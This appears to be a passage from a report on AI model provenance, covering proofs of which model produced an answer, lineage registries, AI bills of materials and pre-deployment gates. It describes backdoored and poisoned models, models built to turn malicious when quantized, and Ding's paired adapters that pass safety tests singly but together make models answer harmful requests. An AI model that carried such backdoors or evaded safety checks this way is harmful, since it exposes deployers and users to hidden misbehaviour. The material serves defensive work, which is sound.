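FlashProve works only with mixture-of-experts models, so it couldn't yet cover an ordinary model like M. It also handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, much less than many real conversations. It hides the model's weights but not its architecture, and Anthropic warns that the time it takes to produce a proof might reveal something about the weights. The provider creates the proof after sending the answer. Exame's *Anthropic cria sistema para verificar qual IA gerou uma resposta* (2026) notes that a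 customer may therefore receive a tampered answer before anyone detects the problem.

The software needs more checking too. Anthropic's team proved the protocol's security properties in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A slow reference verifier in Lean accepts only statements that these proofs cover. A faster verifier, written in C++, agreed with it on every test but has no such guarantee. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system. Ticong writes in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the project is an unmaintained research prototype and that Anthropic has not announced plans to use it in its commercial services.

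Even a perfect proof shows only that the weights are the ones behind the commitment. Customers still need to know that the commitment belongs to M. An evaluator can solve this by asking for proofs while testing the model, then telling customers which commitment the proofs matched. The commitment contains no information about the model's parents.

### The gap between the proof and ordinary serving

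FlashProve proves what the whole-number version of a model would output if it always picked the highest-scoring token. Commercial services normally use floating-point arithmetic and often choose at random among the likely tokens, and either difference can change the output.

Ticong reports that Anthropic compared 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference with the whole-number model's top choice at each position, and none matched at every position. The two versions could still behave similarly. If they agreed on 97% of tokens, for example, a 200-token reply would match completely only about 0.2% of the time.

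A provider could close the gap by serving the whole-number version, but would have to give up random sampling and probably some speed. Alternatively, the verifier could accept tokens that the whole-number model ranks slightly below its first choice. FlashProve has a scoring policy of this kind, and Ticong notes that it gives a narrower assurance. A policy loose enough to accept all honest floating-point answers may also accept answers from a closely related model. A provider might then pass while running Q instead of M, which is the kind of substitution a customer would want to catch.

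### Cheaper checks

If M's weights are public, the provider doesn't need to hide them, and a checker with a suitable GPU can run the same question and answer through M. But different GPUs round differently, so the checker's results may not match the provider's exactly. In *TOPLOC*, Ong and Ferrante have the provider send a compact summary of the model's internal values that tolerates these differences. The summary takes up 258 bytes for every 32 new tokens, or about 8 kilobytes for 1,024 tokens, compared with FlashProve's 19 megabytes. Checking an answer is also much faster than generating it.

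This kind of check can also distinguish Q from M. MATS, a research program in Berkeley, lists a similar method, Activation-DiFR, that detects 4-bit quantization from only two output tokens. It gave a service running a quantized model a more suspicious score than an honest service in more than 99.9% of comparisons.

CCSD, a group at the University of Buenos Aires, describes CommitLLM, a scheme in which the provider commits to its work during normal operation and proves it only during an audit. Customers can do their part of the check without a GPU.

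Auditing a random sample would make even FlashProve affordable. Suppose a provider signs all its answers as it sends them, so that it can't change them later, and a customer then picks k of them at random and asks for proofs. If the provider used the wrong model for a share q of the answers, the chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If 5% of answers are affected, an audit of 100 proofs has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one of them. The proofs would take one GPU about 16 minutes, however many requests the service handled that day. But if an intruder altered one answer in a million, the same audit would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding an altered answer.

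## What a lineage registry must record

A customer with proof that M's weights produced an answer would still have to look up where M came from. A lineage registry is a database that lists models, their parents, and how each was made. No registry covers every model. The closest thing is the parent information on Hugging Face, which uploaders enter themselves.

### Hugging Face's model trees

On Hugging Face, M's uploader can name both B and C in the base_model field of M's model card, which accepts one name or a list. The site shows the parents on M's page and lets visitors search for models derived from a given parent. It displays these links as a "model tree", with a model's fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantized copies beneath it. OpenCSG's *Model Tree* describes a similar arrangement on another hub.

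Model cards are optional, according to Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation*, so nobody has to fill in the base model field. Hugging Face's staff fill some gaps by hand. In late 2024, staff member davanstrien suggested an entry for someone else's model (*Add base model metadata*), and a maintainer accepted it. Filling gaps by hand is slow on a site with millions of repositories.

An entry made honestly can also become wrong, because it records the parent's name but no digest. If B's maker uploads new weights, M's page will link to a version of B that M's maker never used.

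The dataset behind *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (2025) shows these entries as of March 2025. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which had about 2 million downloads, has no parent in the dataset, although its name includes "Qwen". CogView4-6B, an image generator, is listed as a fine-tune of the language model glm-4-9b. A fine-tune normally has as many weights as its parent, but the names suggest 6 billion for CogView4 and 9 billion for glm-4-9b, so CogView4 more likely uses the language model as a component.

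An empty parent field is also ambiguous, because it can mean that a model has no parent or that its parent is unknown. The dataset leaves the field empty for both Llama 3.1 8B, a base model it labels "source", and DeepSeek's model, which it labels "unknown". The more than 60% of models that Bin Adil and Aamir found to have no documented parent therefore probably include some that never had one. A registry needs an explicit "no parent" entry to distinguish the two cases.

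In their study of Hugging Face's family trees, Laufer and colleagues also used metadata and model cards to measure how traits change within a family. Members of a family resembled one another more than they resembled outsiders, but two siblings tended to be more alike than a parent and its child. Someone who tried to find C's missing parent by choosing the most similar model card might therefore pick its sibling B instead of A. Models drifted in consistent directions, such as from supporting many languages to only English. Model cards also became shorter and relied more on templates and automatically generated text.

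### Why makers leave parents out

Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use such models in software on GitHub. Only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the users had traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. These were the main obstacles:

| Obstacle | Publishers | Users |
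|---|---|---|
| Information scattered across hubs, code sites and papers | 54.0% | 42.1% |
| Base model not documented | 40.0% | 45.3% |
| Several overlapping modifications | 36.0% | 24.2% |
| No link from a model to its parents | 36.0% | 22.1% |
| No standard format for lineage | 34.0% | 27.4% |

Incomplete documentation seems to result more from time pressure than from secrecy. 64.1% of publishers said time pressure always or often kept them from completing their documentation, compared with 10.3% who said this about proprietary base model details. These percentages are rough because only about 7% of the publishers and 5% of the users contacted took part.

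Users wanted a rule requiring publishers to disclose parent models and other dependencies. Publishers liked the idea of a visual lineage graph, but one compared tracking every data source and library behind a complex model to counting grains of sand. Among publishers, 60% expected resistance to a mandatory standard format, as did 34.7% of users. No publisher thought that tools for generating such records automatically would be an improvement.

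That complaint applies much less to parent models. M has two parents, and the merging tool has already read their names and shares from a configuration file. If the tool also hashed the parents and saved the result, M's maker would have almost nothing left to write. A registry would probably get more entries if it required makers to list parent models but left the full list of data sources optional.

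### Licence terms that disappear between parent and child

A parent model's licence can impose conditions on its descendants. If B's licence forbids commercial use of B and anything made from it, M's maker can't lift the ban by publishing M under a more permissive licence. Laufer and colleagues found that licences tend to drift from restrictive commercial terms towards permissive or copyleft ones (copyleft requires derivatives to keep the same terms). The new licence often violates the old one.

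*Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simple test for such conflicts. The test checks whether each licence permits, forbids or requires each kind of action, such as commercial use. A child's licence may restrict something that the parent's permits, but it has to keep every ban and requirement in the parent's licence.

M has to pass this test for both parents. If B's licence forbids commercial use and C's permits it, M's must forbid it. If B's licence requires something that C's forbids, no licence for M can comply with both, and M's maker needs special permission from the owner of B or C. A registry that records only one parent would not show this conflict.

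Wang and colleagues examined 68,778 supply chains, each leading from a program on GitHub to a model it uses and in some cases to a dataset behind that model. They found at least one licence conflict in 52% of the chains, which is not the share of models that violate their parents' licences. They list conflicts between models and their base models separately, and the percentages suggest there were only 49. The most common was an Apache-2.0 model with an MIT-licensed parent. Both licences are permissive and software projects routinely combine them, so the test may be too strict. An Apache-2.0 model built on Llama 2, which has its own restrictions, is a clearer problem, but accounted for only 4.08% of the conflicts between models and their parents. Developers confirmed 11 of the 60 conflicts the researchers reported to them, none of which was between a model and its parent.

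*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) examined 317,133 language models and found that more than half of the entries for licence and for method of derivation were empty. The researchers trained a program to predict these entries from a model's tags and the names of the settings in its configuration file. Adding the predictions raised the number of chains of parent and child models with a method given for every step from 31,795 to 131,788. The links between parents and children were already on record, and the program did not find missing parents.

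They also looked at the sequence of licences along each chain. The share of sequences with an incompatible step rose only slightly, from 34.8% to 36.8%, once the predictions filled the gaps. These percentages match 87 of 250 and 154 of 419 distinct sequences, so they appear to count each sequence once, however many models share it. They don't measure the share of models with a licensing problem.

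Predicted licences are useful for studying a hub, but a registry shouldn't enter one as C's licence. A licence is permission from the rights holder, and a program can't grant it by guessing what C's maker would have typed. If C's maker stated no licence, the registry should record "none stated".

### Bills of materials

Companies often record the parts of their software in a software bill of materials (SBOM). The maintainers of the two widely used formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, have extended both to AI. Both can now describe models, datasets, lineage and licences, according to *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a policy memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank.

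SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX express descent differently. SPDX 3.0 lets the author list M and B as separate items and connect them with a relationship such as "descendant of". Its AI profile adds fields for the model's limitations, training and other details. CycloneDX has a component type for machine-learning models, with a built-in model card. A component can also have a "pedigree", which lists its ancestors as components that can carry their own digests. Either format could therefore link M to the exact files of B and C, but only if the author includes the digests.

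In May 2026 the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies published a list of what a software bill of materials (SBOM) for AI should contain. The list, written by the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, has 50 elements in seven groups, and none of them is mandatory. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the announcement by the French agency ANSSI, presents the list as guidance on what people can reasonably expect from an SBOM for AI.

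Thirteen of the elements describe models. They include a hash value and the algorithm that produced it, but no separate element for a model's parents. Lineage appears under "Model description", together with the model's capabilities and limitations. The SBOM's author can also record that one component is "largely derived" from another, using a general relationship in the group of elements about the SBOM itself.

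| Format | M's own digest | M's parents | Shares in the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's base_model field | No | Names only | No |
| SPDX 3.0 | Yes | A relationship to each parent | No standard field |
| CycloneDX | Yes | A list of ancestors, with optional digests | No standard field |
| G7 elements | Yes | Part of a description, or a general relationship | No |
| Friedman and Leiserson's proposal | Yes | A separate field for one or more models | No |

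If M's maker follows the G7 list, a program can hash M's files, compare the result with the record, and check the author's signature. If the maker also lists B and C as components with their own hashes and connects them to M, the program can follow those links. But writing "merged from two medical models" in the description also covers lineage under the list, and no program can identify B and C from that.

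Even with the relationship in place, the program can't distinguish a merge from a fine-tune or detect that C is missing. "Largely derived" has no threshold, so a maker might reasonably leave out a parent that contributed 10%. The hash may cover the weights, the model file or another related file, so two companies could correctly publish different hashes for the same model.

Friedman and Leiserson argue that the G7 list can't serve as a minimum standard while every element is optional, and that some elements are too vague for companies to apply consistently. Their own list has a separate field for lineage, though they warn that it may be hard to fill in after heavy retraining or merging. They also want suppliers to record what they don't know. Many of the largest suppliers treat lineage as a trade secret, so the field would often be blank for the most widely used models, but buyers would see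 that the information was missing.

### Giving suppliers a reason to keep records

Adoption is at an early stage. Friedman and Leiserson know of at least two open-source projects for creating bills of materials for AI, several companies that sell the service, and more than one major contractor that claims to keep such records internally.

The memo proposes creating demand through contracts and government purchasing. Buyers would first require suppliers to keep an inventory of the models, data and software in their products, good enough to show quickly whether a newly discovered flaw affects those products. Suppliers wouldn't have to share the inventory. The payment card industry already has a similar rule for software components. Meanwhile, a working group of companies, researchers and officials would agree on a minimum set of fields. The memo's model legislation gives the responsible official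 540 days to publish that set and another 180 days to make it a condition of new contracts.

A requirement to hand over a bill of materials is relatively easy to enforce, because a buyer can see whether the document exists and is well formed. If the buyer later finds a component missing from it, the omission may be a breach of contract. A requirement to keep an internal inventory is weaker, as Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge, because the buyer has to take the supplier's word that the inventory exists. Friedman led the American government's work on SBOMs for years, so he is not a neutral observer, but the survey also suggests that many publishers won't adopt a format without outside pressure.

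Purchasing rules don't apply to C's maker if the maker is a hobbyist who sells nothing. They could still affect C indirectly, because a company that has to account for every model in its products has a reason to choose a well-documented fine-tune over an undocumented one.

### A record for M

A registry should record what its users need. Someone who has only M's files needs M's own digests to find its record. Tracing M's ancestry requires the digests of B and C, since their names may change. An auditor needs the shares and the recipe to repeat the merge, and a buyer needs the licence and test results. Anyone deciding whether to rely on the record needs to know who made each claim and on what basis.

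With the digests from the earlier examples, M's record might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Digests | File manifest, 7c1e…; separate tensor digest | Anyone with the files can recompute them |
| Names | Account and title on each hub, with dates | Declared |
| Relation to parents | Weighted merge | Attested, rebuilt |
| Parents and shares | B, 2fa0…, 0.6; C, 91d4…, 0.4 | Attested, rebuilt |
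| Recipe | Configuration file, e08b…; merge tool, version 1.3 | Attested, rebuilt |
| Licence | Research use only | Declared |
| Evaluations | Digest of each test report, with the tester's name | Attested by the tester |
| Signer | The maker's login identity | Anyone can check the signature |
| Status | Current | Declared |

The last column uses four terms. A claim is "declared" if somebody typed it in, and "attested" if an identifiable party signed it together with M's digest. It is "rebuilt" if an independent party followed the recipe and got the same file. It is "inferred" if a program estimated it from the weights or outputs. An inferred claim should include the program's version, the score and the models the program used for comparison.

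These terms don't form a simple ranking, because a careful inference from the weights may be more reliable than a signed statement from an anonymous account. A claim can also have more than one basis, and sources may contradict one another. The registry should therefore store each claim separately, with its author, date and evidence, rather than reduce them all to a single "verified" mark.

M's record, like M's attestation, can leave out A, but the registry should show the basis for each step from M back to A. If B's maker has signed a statement that B comes from A, while C's link to A is based on a comparison of weights, the registry could report that M descends from A through B (attested) and through C (inferred). It should not label the path through C "rebuilt" just because an auditor repeated the merge.

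Each model's record should list only its parents, and the registry should work out the children from those records. A model's developer can't know who will fine-tune it after its release. The G7 text allows a model's description to mention known derivatives, but such a list will soon be out of date for a popular model.

Storage would cost very little. At 2 kilobytes each, records for all 2.9 million repositories would take up about 6 gigabytes, less than half the size of M. Most of the cost would come from collecting the claims and handling disagreements about them.

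### MGit

*MGit* (Hao, Mendoza and colleagues, 2024) presents a working lineage graph for an organization's own models. Each model is a node. A provenance link shows that one model was derived from another, and a version link shows that one model replaced another in use. If M's maker later trains a replacement from scratch, the new model gets a version link to M but no provenance link, because it inherits nothing from M's weights.

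A node can also have a creation function, which is code that makes the model from its parents. If A's developer fixes a fault in A, MGit can run these functions to create new versions of B and C, then M, then Q and L. It creates each new version only after all of that model's parents are ready. It never overwrites the old versions, so people can check the new ones before using them.

The researchers tried this on RoBERTa, an older language model, and nine models fine-tuned from it. They trained RoBERTa to better handle misspellings and other errors, then used MGit to recreate the nine descendants with their original training data. Most of the new versions handled errors better than the old ones on most tests, though some did worse.

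In a user study, 20 computer science students looked for faulty models in a collection of 91. Those with MGit found an average of 5.3 of the 8 faulty models in 15 minutes, compared with 0.5 for those who used ordinary tools. Students with MGit also took less time to update a model and its descendant, 11.3 minutes compared with 35.7. The 35.7-minute figure is an underestimate, because six of the ten students without MGit ran out of time and the researchers counted them as taking the full 40 minutes.

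The students received a complete graph that the researchers had built by hand. The study therefore shows how useful good records are, but not how easily an organization can get them. MGit can also build a graph automatically by comparing models' layers, and it placed 22 of 23 language models from Hugging Face correctly. But it gives each new model only one parent, the closest match, so somebody would have to add M's second parent. It also doesn't track changes in datasets, and would miss the influence of a teacher model that generated training data.

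A registry that uses signatures needs to restore weights exactly, which MGit's storage method does not always do. MGit hashes each tensor and stores identical ones only once, which preserves every bit. To save more space, it can also store a child model as a compressed difference from its parent, which reduced storage by up to seven times. This step rounds the differences, which slightly alters the weights. A copy of M restored this way would perform almost the same as the original but would no longer match the digest in its record.

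### Private parents

If B is a private model that M's maker uses under contract, the record can contain B's digest without its name or location. Nobody can recover B's weights from the digest. If B's owner later announces a fault in the model with that digest, M's users will know that the fault may affect them.

The digest still reveals something. If two competitors' products both list 2fa0… as a parent, anyone can see that they share a base. M's maker can hide this by publishing

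c = H(r ‖ d)

where d is B's digest and r is a long random number that the maker keeps secret. The value c commits M's maker to one particular parent, and an auditor who receives r and d can check it. But nobody else can match c to a warning about B, so M's users depend on the maker to read the warning and respond.

As a compromise, the maker can give the parent's real digest to an operator who keeps it confidential and notifies the maker when a warning matches. This makes the operator an attractive target for anyone who wants to know which companies use which models, but for most commercial products it still seems better than omitting the parent. Cursor could have registered Composer 2's parent this way before launch, and Moonshot could then have warned Cursor about a fault without either company announcing their arrangement.

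### Disputes and corrections

A registry open to outside claims will attract accusations like the one about Huawei's Pangu model. The operator should keep the maker's account in the record. It can store the accusation alongside as an inferred claim, add the maker's reply, and mark the parentage as disputed. It should also notify the maker before publishing an accusation, in case the match is false. If the maker later provides early checkpoints or an outsider rebuilds the model, the operator can add that evidence to the same record.

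Honest makers will need to correct mistakes too. Suppose M's maker discovers that the second parent was an earlier version of C. The maker should sign a new claim that refers to the old one, and the registry should keep both. If the old claim disappeared, users who had relied on it couldn't tell what had changed, and statements that cited it by its hash would point to nothing. The registry must also decide who may correct a record after the maker has lost its key or gone out of business. Otherwise, anyone who took over an abandoned account could change the recorded lineage of its models.

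A registry can handle name changes more easily if it identifies each model by its digest and treats names only as dated labels. M's record might show that one account published it until March and another account published it afterwards. If a stranger registers the abandoned name and uploads different weights, the registry gives those weights a new record with no connection to M's.

An exact copy of M on another hub has the same file digests, so it belongs in the same record even if its uploader left the parent field blank. For a re-sharded copy, the registry can match the tensor digest instead. The registry should still keep each hub's licence entry separately, since an uploader might copy M's weights but change the licence.

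### Who should run it

A hub is in the best position to collect records. It can hash files during upload and could refuse a model until the uploader names its parents or selects "none" or "unknown". But it has access only to what people upload, and its operators may be reluctant to burden uploaders. They can also delete records or change the hub's rules at any time.

A company can keep a much more complete registry of the models it uses, including private ones, and MGit shows this can work. Outsiders can't see the registry, so they have to rely on the company to search it honestly when a fault appears.

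A government can require its suppliers to provide records and punish them for false ones. But its authority stops at its borders, and developers may not trust a foreign government with a list of their private models. The G7 agencies have so far avoided creating obligations.

A shared transparency log would let several hubs and companies publish signed claims that none of them could delete unnoticed. The log's operator would not need to judge whether the claims were true. Competitors could therefore agree on a log more easily, but somebody else would have to handle disputes, lost keys and spam.

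A shared log for public claims seems the best foundation. Hubs would collect entries, companies would keep private records, and governments would require both through their contracts. An independent body could settle disputes, perhaps the same neutral nonprofit that Friedman and Leiserson suggest should lead the work on a common set of fields.

Hugging Face could start without waiting for any of this. When an uploader names a parent on the same site, it could automatically add the digests of that parent's current files and ask the uploader to confirm the version. The uploader would still only be declaring the parent, but the declaration would refer to specific weights.

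## Reviewing a variant before it is deployed

A company that finds a variant in a registry still has to decide whether to run it. Many companies are poorly prepared for that decision. According to Help Net Security, enterprises rarely keep records of how they change models after downloading them.

One solution is a deployment gate, a fixed series of checks that every model must pass before it runs on the company's servers. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose a gate that can admit a model, block it, or quarantine it until somebody supplies the missing evidence. The gate records the reasons for each decision. Their position paper reports no test results, but they plan to measure how long the checks take and how often the gate stops a harmless model.

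A complete gate would have these steps:

1. Verify the signatures on the model's files.
2. Compare the model's lineage with the company's policy.
3. Check the licences of the model and its ancestors.
4. Scan the files for executable code.
5. Test the model as it will run, with its adapter, precision and prompts.
6. Sign an approval that contains the digests of everything tested.
7. Make the servers refuse to load anything whose digest has no approval.

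The scan has to come before the test because loading a file in an unsafe format can run an attacker's code. The other early steps come first mainly because they are quick. Checking a signature takes minutes at most, while a thorough test can take days.

### Provenance before behaviour

Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend a similar order in a white paper announced on 16 October 2026 (Scovetta, 2026, *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*). Their advice, as summarised by Help Net Security, is to "establish provenance before behavior". They explain that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves".

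Suppose a company tests a model for a week and then finds that it downloaded the files from an impostor's account. The test results apply to the impostor's model, which may contain a backdoor that no test triggered. If the company had checked the signature first, it would not have spent a week testing the wrong model.

A company that insisted on signatures could use very few of the models on public hubs. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise recording a missing signature as an open risk, which lets a company decide case by case. It might accept that risk for a program that sorts internal documents, but not for one that can send payments.

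The white paper also sorts the risks of open-weight models into five categories: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction, and bias. These categories contain 30 specific types of risk, which a company can use as a checklist when choosing tests.

### Taking L and Q through the first four steps

Suppose a hospital wants to use adapter L in a research project. L's maker trained and tested it on M, but the hospital's hardware can only run Q, the 4-bit copy of M. So the hospital plans to load L onto Q.

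**Signatures.** The signatures on L and Q are both valid, but L's signed record lists M (digest 7c1e…) as the required model, and Q's digest is d35b…. A strict gate would block the pair because of this mismatch. A more useful gate would check Q's build record, find that Q is a quantized copy of M, and send the pair on for testing as a new variant. If Q's record listed a different parent, the gate should block the pair.

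**Lineage.** C's maker never signed a statement about C's parents, so the ancestry of both L and Q has a gap. The hospital's policy has to specify which gaps are acceptable. For research, it might allow a link inferred from the weights, but require a signed statement for anything that affects patients.

Some lineage policies concern a model's country or company of origin. Splunk's *Mitigating AI Supply Chain Risk Through Model Origin Visibility* cites an American law that bans DeepSeek's models from intelligence agencies' systems. It also cites a March 2026 draft clause for government contracts that would exclude AI components from outside the United States. A company can't apply such rules from the publisher's name alone. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* points out that some models in NVIDIA's Nemotron family descend from Alibaba's Qwen, while others descend from Meta's Llama or NVIDIA's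 own base models.

The policy also has to define when one model counts as descended from another. Cisco notes that licensors, standards bodies and AI laboratories use different definitions, so reviewers can reasonably disagree about whether two models are related. For example, a ban on "models derived from Qwen" might or might not cover a model trained on Qwen's answers.

**Licences.** M's licence allows research use only, so the hospital can continue its project but couldn't sell a product based on L and Q. It also has to read the licences of A, B, C, Q and L, even if the models' pages call them "open". Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026) explains that models described as open can have very different licence terms and restrictions on use.

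**Executable code.** The gate should reject formats such as Pickle and scan the files for scripts. If doubts remain after the scan, Tan and colleagues suggest loading the model in an isolated environment and watching whether it starts other programs or tries to connect to the internet. The hospital can also convert a suspect file to a format that stores only tensors. This changes the file's digest, so the hospital itself has to sign the converted copy.

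### Testing the model that will run

The hospital now has to test L on Q, because L's corrections were fitted to M's weights and Q's weights are slightly different. In the earlier example, L added 0.0020 to a weight of 0.5004, while rounding to 4 bits could move a weight by up to 0.05, or 25 times as much. Rounding errors go in both directions and partly cancel out when the network adds up many products, so L may still work well on Q.

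Testing four combinations would help the hospital find the cause of any problem. Suppose it sends each one the same harmful requests and gets these results, which are invented for illustration:

| Underlying model | Harmful answers without L | Harmful answers with L |
|---|---|---|
| M | 2% | 4% |
| Q | 3% | 12% |

L adds 2 percentage points on M, and quantization adds 1 point without L. If these effects simply added up, L on Q would give harmful answers 5% of the time. The other 7 points come from the combination, which neither L's maker nor Q's maker had reason to test.

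The test should use the same system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every question), sampling settings and tools as the finished service. Microsoft's *Securing generative AI models on Azure AI Foundry* also advises companies to test any model as part of their complete system. The hospital should include legitimate requests too, because a safe model is useless if it refuses ordinary medical questions.

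Companies don't have to write all the tests themselves. On 1 December 2026 NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a free set of tools that it developed with Microsoft and other companies. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026), it combines evaluations with further training to correct weaknesses found in the evaluations. This training produces another variant with a new digest, and that variant has to go through the gate too.

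The number of test requests also matters. If a change raised the rate of harmful answers from 5.6% to 16.0%, a test with 50 requests would find about 3 harmful answers before the change and 8 after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 200 requests, the counts would be about 11 and 32, and chance would be a much less likely explanation.

Results also depend on who or what judges the answers. Ding (2026), in *Colluding LoRA*, tested the unmodified Llama3-8B on HarmBench and used two programs to assess its answers. LlamaGuard3 classified 26.4% of them as harmful, and HarmBench's own classifier 5.6%. If the hospital compared its own result from one program with a published result from the other, it might mistake the difference between the programs for a large change in safety. It should run its own tests on both the parent and the variant, using the same judge.

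### Why a variant can't inherit its parent's results

An evaluation describes how one set of weights behaved under particular conditions. The weights that make a language model refuse a dangerous request also help it do everything else, so training it on an unrelated task can change its refusals.

In Ding's study, an ordinary adapter trained to help a model write code raised the share of harmful answers from 5.6% to 16.0%. (The unmodified model's figures match those of Llama3-8B on HarmBench.) The adapter wasn't designed to weaken safety, and its files contained nothing for a scanner to find. This is one adapter on one model, so it doesn't show how often ordinary fine-tuning has this effect.

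Merging can also weaken safety. Hammoud and co-authors found that a merged model can inherit poor safety behaviour from a parent, so if C were unsafe, good test results for B would be little evidence that M is safe. Quantization normally changes behaviour less, but in research that Sharif cites, attackers built models that looked harmless at full precision and became malicious once quantized.

Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that fine-tuning, merging and compression can weaken a model's protections while leaving its performance on tasks intact. A company therefore can't rely on a standard test of knowledge to reveal the problem.

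The parent's evaluation is still useful, mostly for the failures it found. If M gives dangerous advice about drug doses, the hospital should assume that L on Q does too until a test shows otherwise, but it can't assume that L on Q would pass the drug-dose test just because M did. The parent's results also give the hospital a baseline and help it decide what to test first.

### Adapters that are harmful only in combination

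People often load several adapters at once, for example one for medical vocabulary and one for a friendly tone. Ding, a researcher at Mercedes-Benz, showed that two adapters can each pass a safety test and still make a model unsafe together. He created pairs of adapters for three models. One adapter in each pair imitated Shakespeare's style and the other improved mathematics. The table gives the share of HarmBench requests that produced harmful answers, as judged by HarmBench's classifier:

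| Model | No adapter | Style adapter | Mathematics adapter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 3.1% | 4.6% | 1.5% | 47.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.5% | 10.5% | 4.0% | 68.6% |
| Llama3-8B | 5.6% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 60.5% |

Most of the adapters made the model slightly safer when used alone, but together they made it comply with ordinary harmful requests, without any secret trigger. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by less than one percentage point, and the adapters improved the model's style and mathematics. A program that looks for unsafe adapters by analysing their weights couldn't clearly distinguish these from harmless ones.

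Ding designed the pairs to behave this way, so the results don't show that combining two random adapters is usually dangerous. The large effect disappeared when he combined each adapter with the coding adapter. The coding and style adapters together gave harmful answers 16.4% of the time, about the same as the coding adapter alone, while the coding and mathematics adapters did so 4.3% of the time. Ding had trained the colluding adapters to refuse harmful requests when used alone, which may explain why adding the mathematics adapter made harmful answers less common.

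A hub can't test for this problem by trying every combination. With n adapters, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty combinations. For 20 adapters, that makes

20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs

2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 combinations

If each test took 10 minutes on one GPU, the pairs would take about 32 hours and all the combinations about 20 years. A hub with 10,000 adapters would have almost 50 million pairs. These figures would be higher if each adapter were tested at more than one strength.

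The hospital's problem is much smaller, because it needs to test only the combinations it plans to use. If it has 20 adapters but its services use only five sets of them, it can test those five and prevent the servers from loading any other combination. It should be especially careful with adapters that one publisher recommends using together, since Ding notes that an attacker could use such a recommendation to get people to load the harmful pair.

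### Approving a model and enforcing the approval

If L on Q passes, somebody at the hospital signs an approval. Because the test result applies only to the exact configuration tested, the approval should list:

- the digests of Q, L, the tokenizer and the configuration files
- the adapter's scaling factor, α/r
- the digest of the system prompt
- the version of the software that runs the model
- the digest of the test report
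- the permitted use, the approver and an expiry date

The hospital's software can hash this list and sign the result as an attestation. Before a server loads a model, it recomputes the digests, compares the settings and looks for a matching approval from someone authorized to give it. If it finds none, it refuses to load the model.

Some servers keep one model in memory and attach different adapters for different users. They have to look up an approval for the whole combination each time, because separate approvals for model Q and adapter L don't cover L attached to Q. The server can avoid hashing the files again by storing their digests when it first loads them, as long as nobody can change the copies in memory.

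Staff will sometimes need to run an unapproved model urgently. If they can only do this by turning off the check, they may forget to turn it back on. A signed exception that expires after a day would be safer, and would leave a record.

The gate will miss some faults, so Tan and colleagues also want approved models to run with as few permissions as possible, limited access to files and the network, and central logging. These limits could have stopped the attack ProjectDiscovery demonstrated, in which a backdoored model sent out a project's credentials. Microsoft and NVIDIA add filters for inputs and outputs, which a company can update much faster than it can retrain a model.

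### When to test again

A changed digest shows that something is different, but a full retest after every change would be wasteful. The size of the change isn't a reliable guide to how much testing is necessary. Each of Ding's adapters had less than 0.5% as many parameters as the model it modified. The kind of change is more informative, and a reasonable policy might look like this:

| Change | Retest | Reason |
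|---|---|---|
| Re-saving or re-sharding, with the same tensor digest, tokenizer and configuration | None, except to confirm that the model loads | The weights are identical |
| New type of GPU or new serving software | Partial | Small numerical differences are likely, and bugs are possible |
| Edited system prompt | Partial, covering safety and the affected tasks | The weights are identical, but the instructions influence every answer |
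| Quantization | Full for safety, partial for skills | Every weight may change slightly |
| New tokenizer | Full | The model may read the same text differently |
| Fine-tuning, merging, or a new adapter or scaling factor | Full | Effects on safety are hard to predict |
| New use or new tools | Full for that use | Earlier tests did not cover it |

A partial retest repeats a fixed sample of earlier questions. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the company should run the full test.

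This policy works only if the company knows about the change. A supplier that hosts a model can replace it without its customers noticing. Foley, a law firm, describes a factory whose inspection tool starts missing defects after the supplier updates the model. It advises manufacturers to require notice of material changes before they reach production, and updated records whenever the supplier retrains the model or changes an important dataset. A customer can also send a hosted model the same questions every day, which may reveal unannounced changes.

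### What developers review themselves

Large developers review their own models before release, but for different purposes. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Microsoft checks its most advanced models for signs of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to manipulate people on a large scale, and rates the risk to national security or public safety as low, medium, high or critical. The rating determines the safeguards. A merge of two 7-billion-parameter models is far from the most advanced, and a low rating for such risks wouldn't show whether the model gives the hospital sound medical advice.

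NVIDIA's review is closer to the first steps of the gate. NVIDIA signs its models and also audits the code and weights of those in its NIM package before release. This helps a customer who runs the model as delivered, but the review no longer covers the model once the customer adds an adapter.

Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service without giving them the weights. These customers can't check a signature, scan the files or compute a digest, so they depend on the developer for the first four steps. They can still test the model before and after fine-tuning, and ask the developer for a version identifier that changes whenever the weights do.

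### When a modifier becomes a provider under EU law

Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose AI model has to document it, summarise its training data and have a copyright policy. Someone who modifies another company's model can become a provider too. In July 2025, the European Commission (2025) published guidelines on when this happens.

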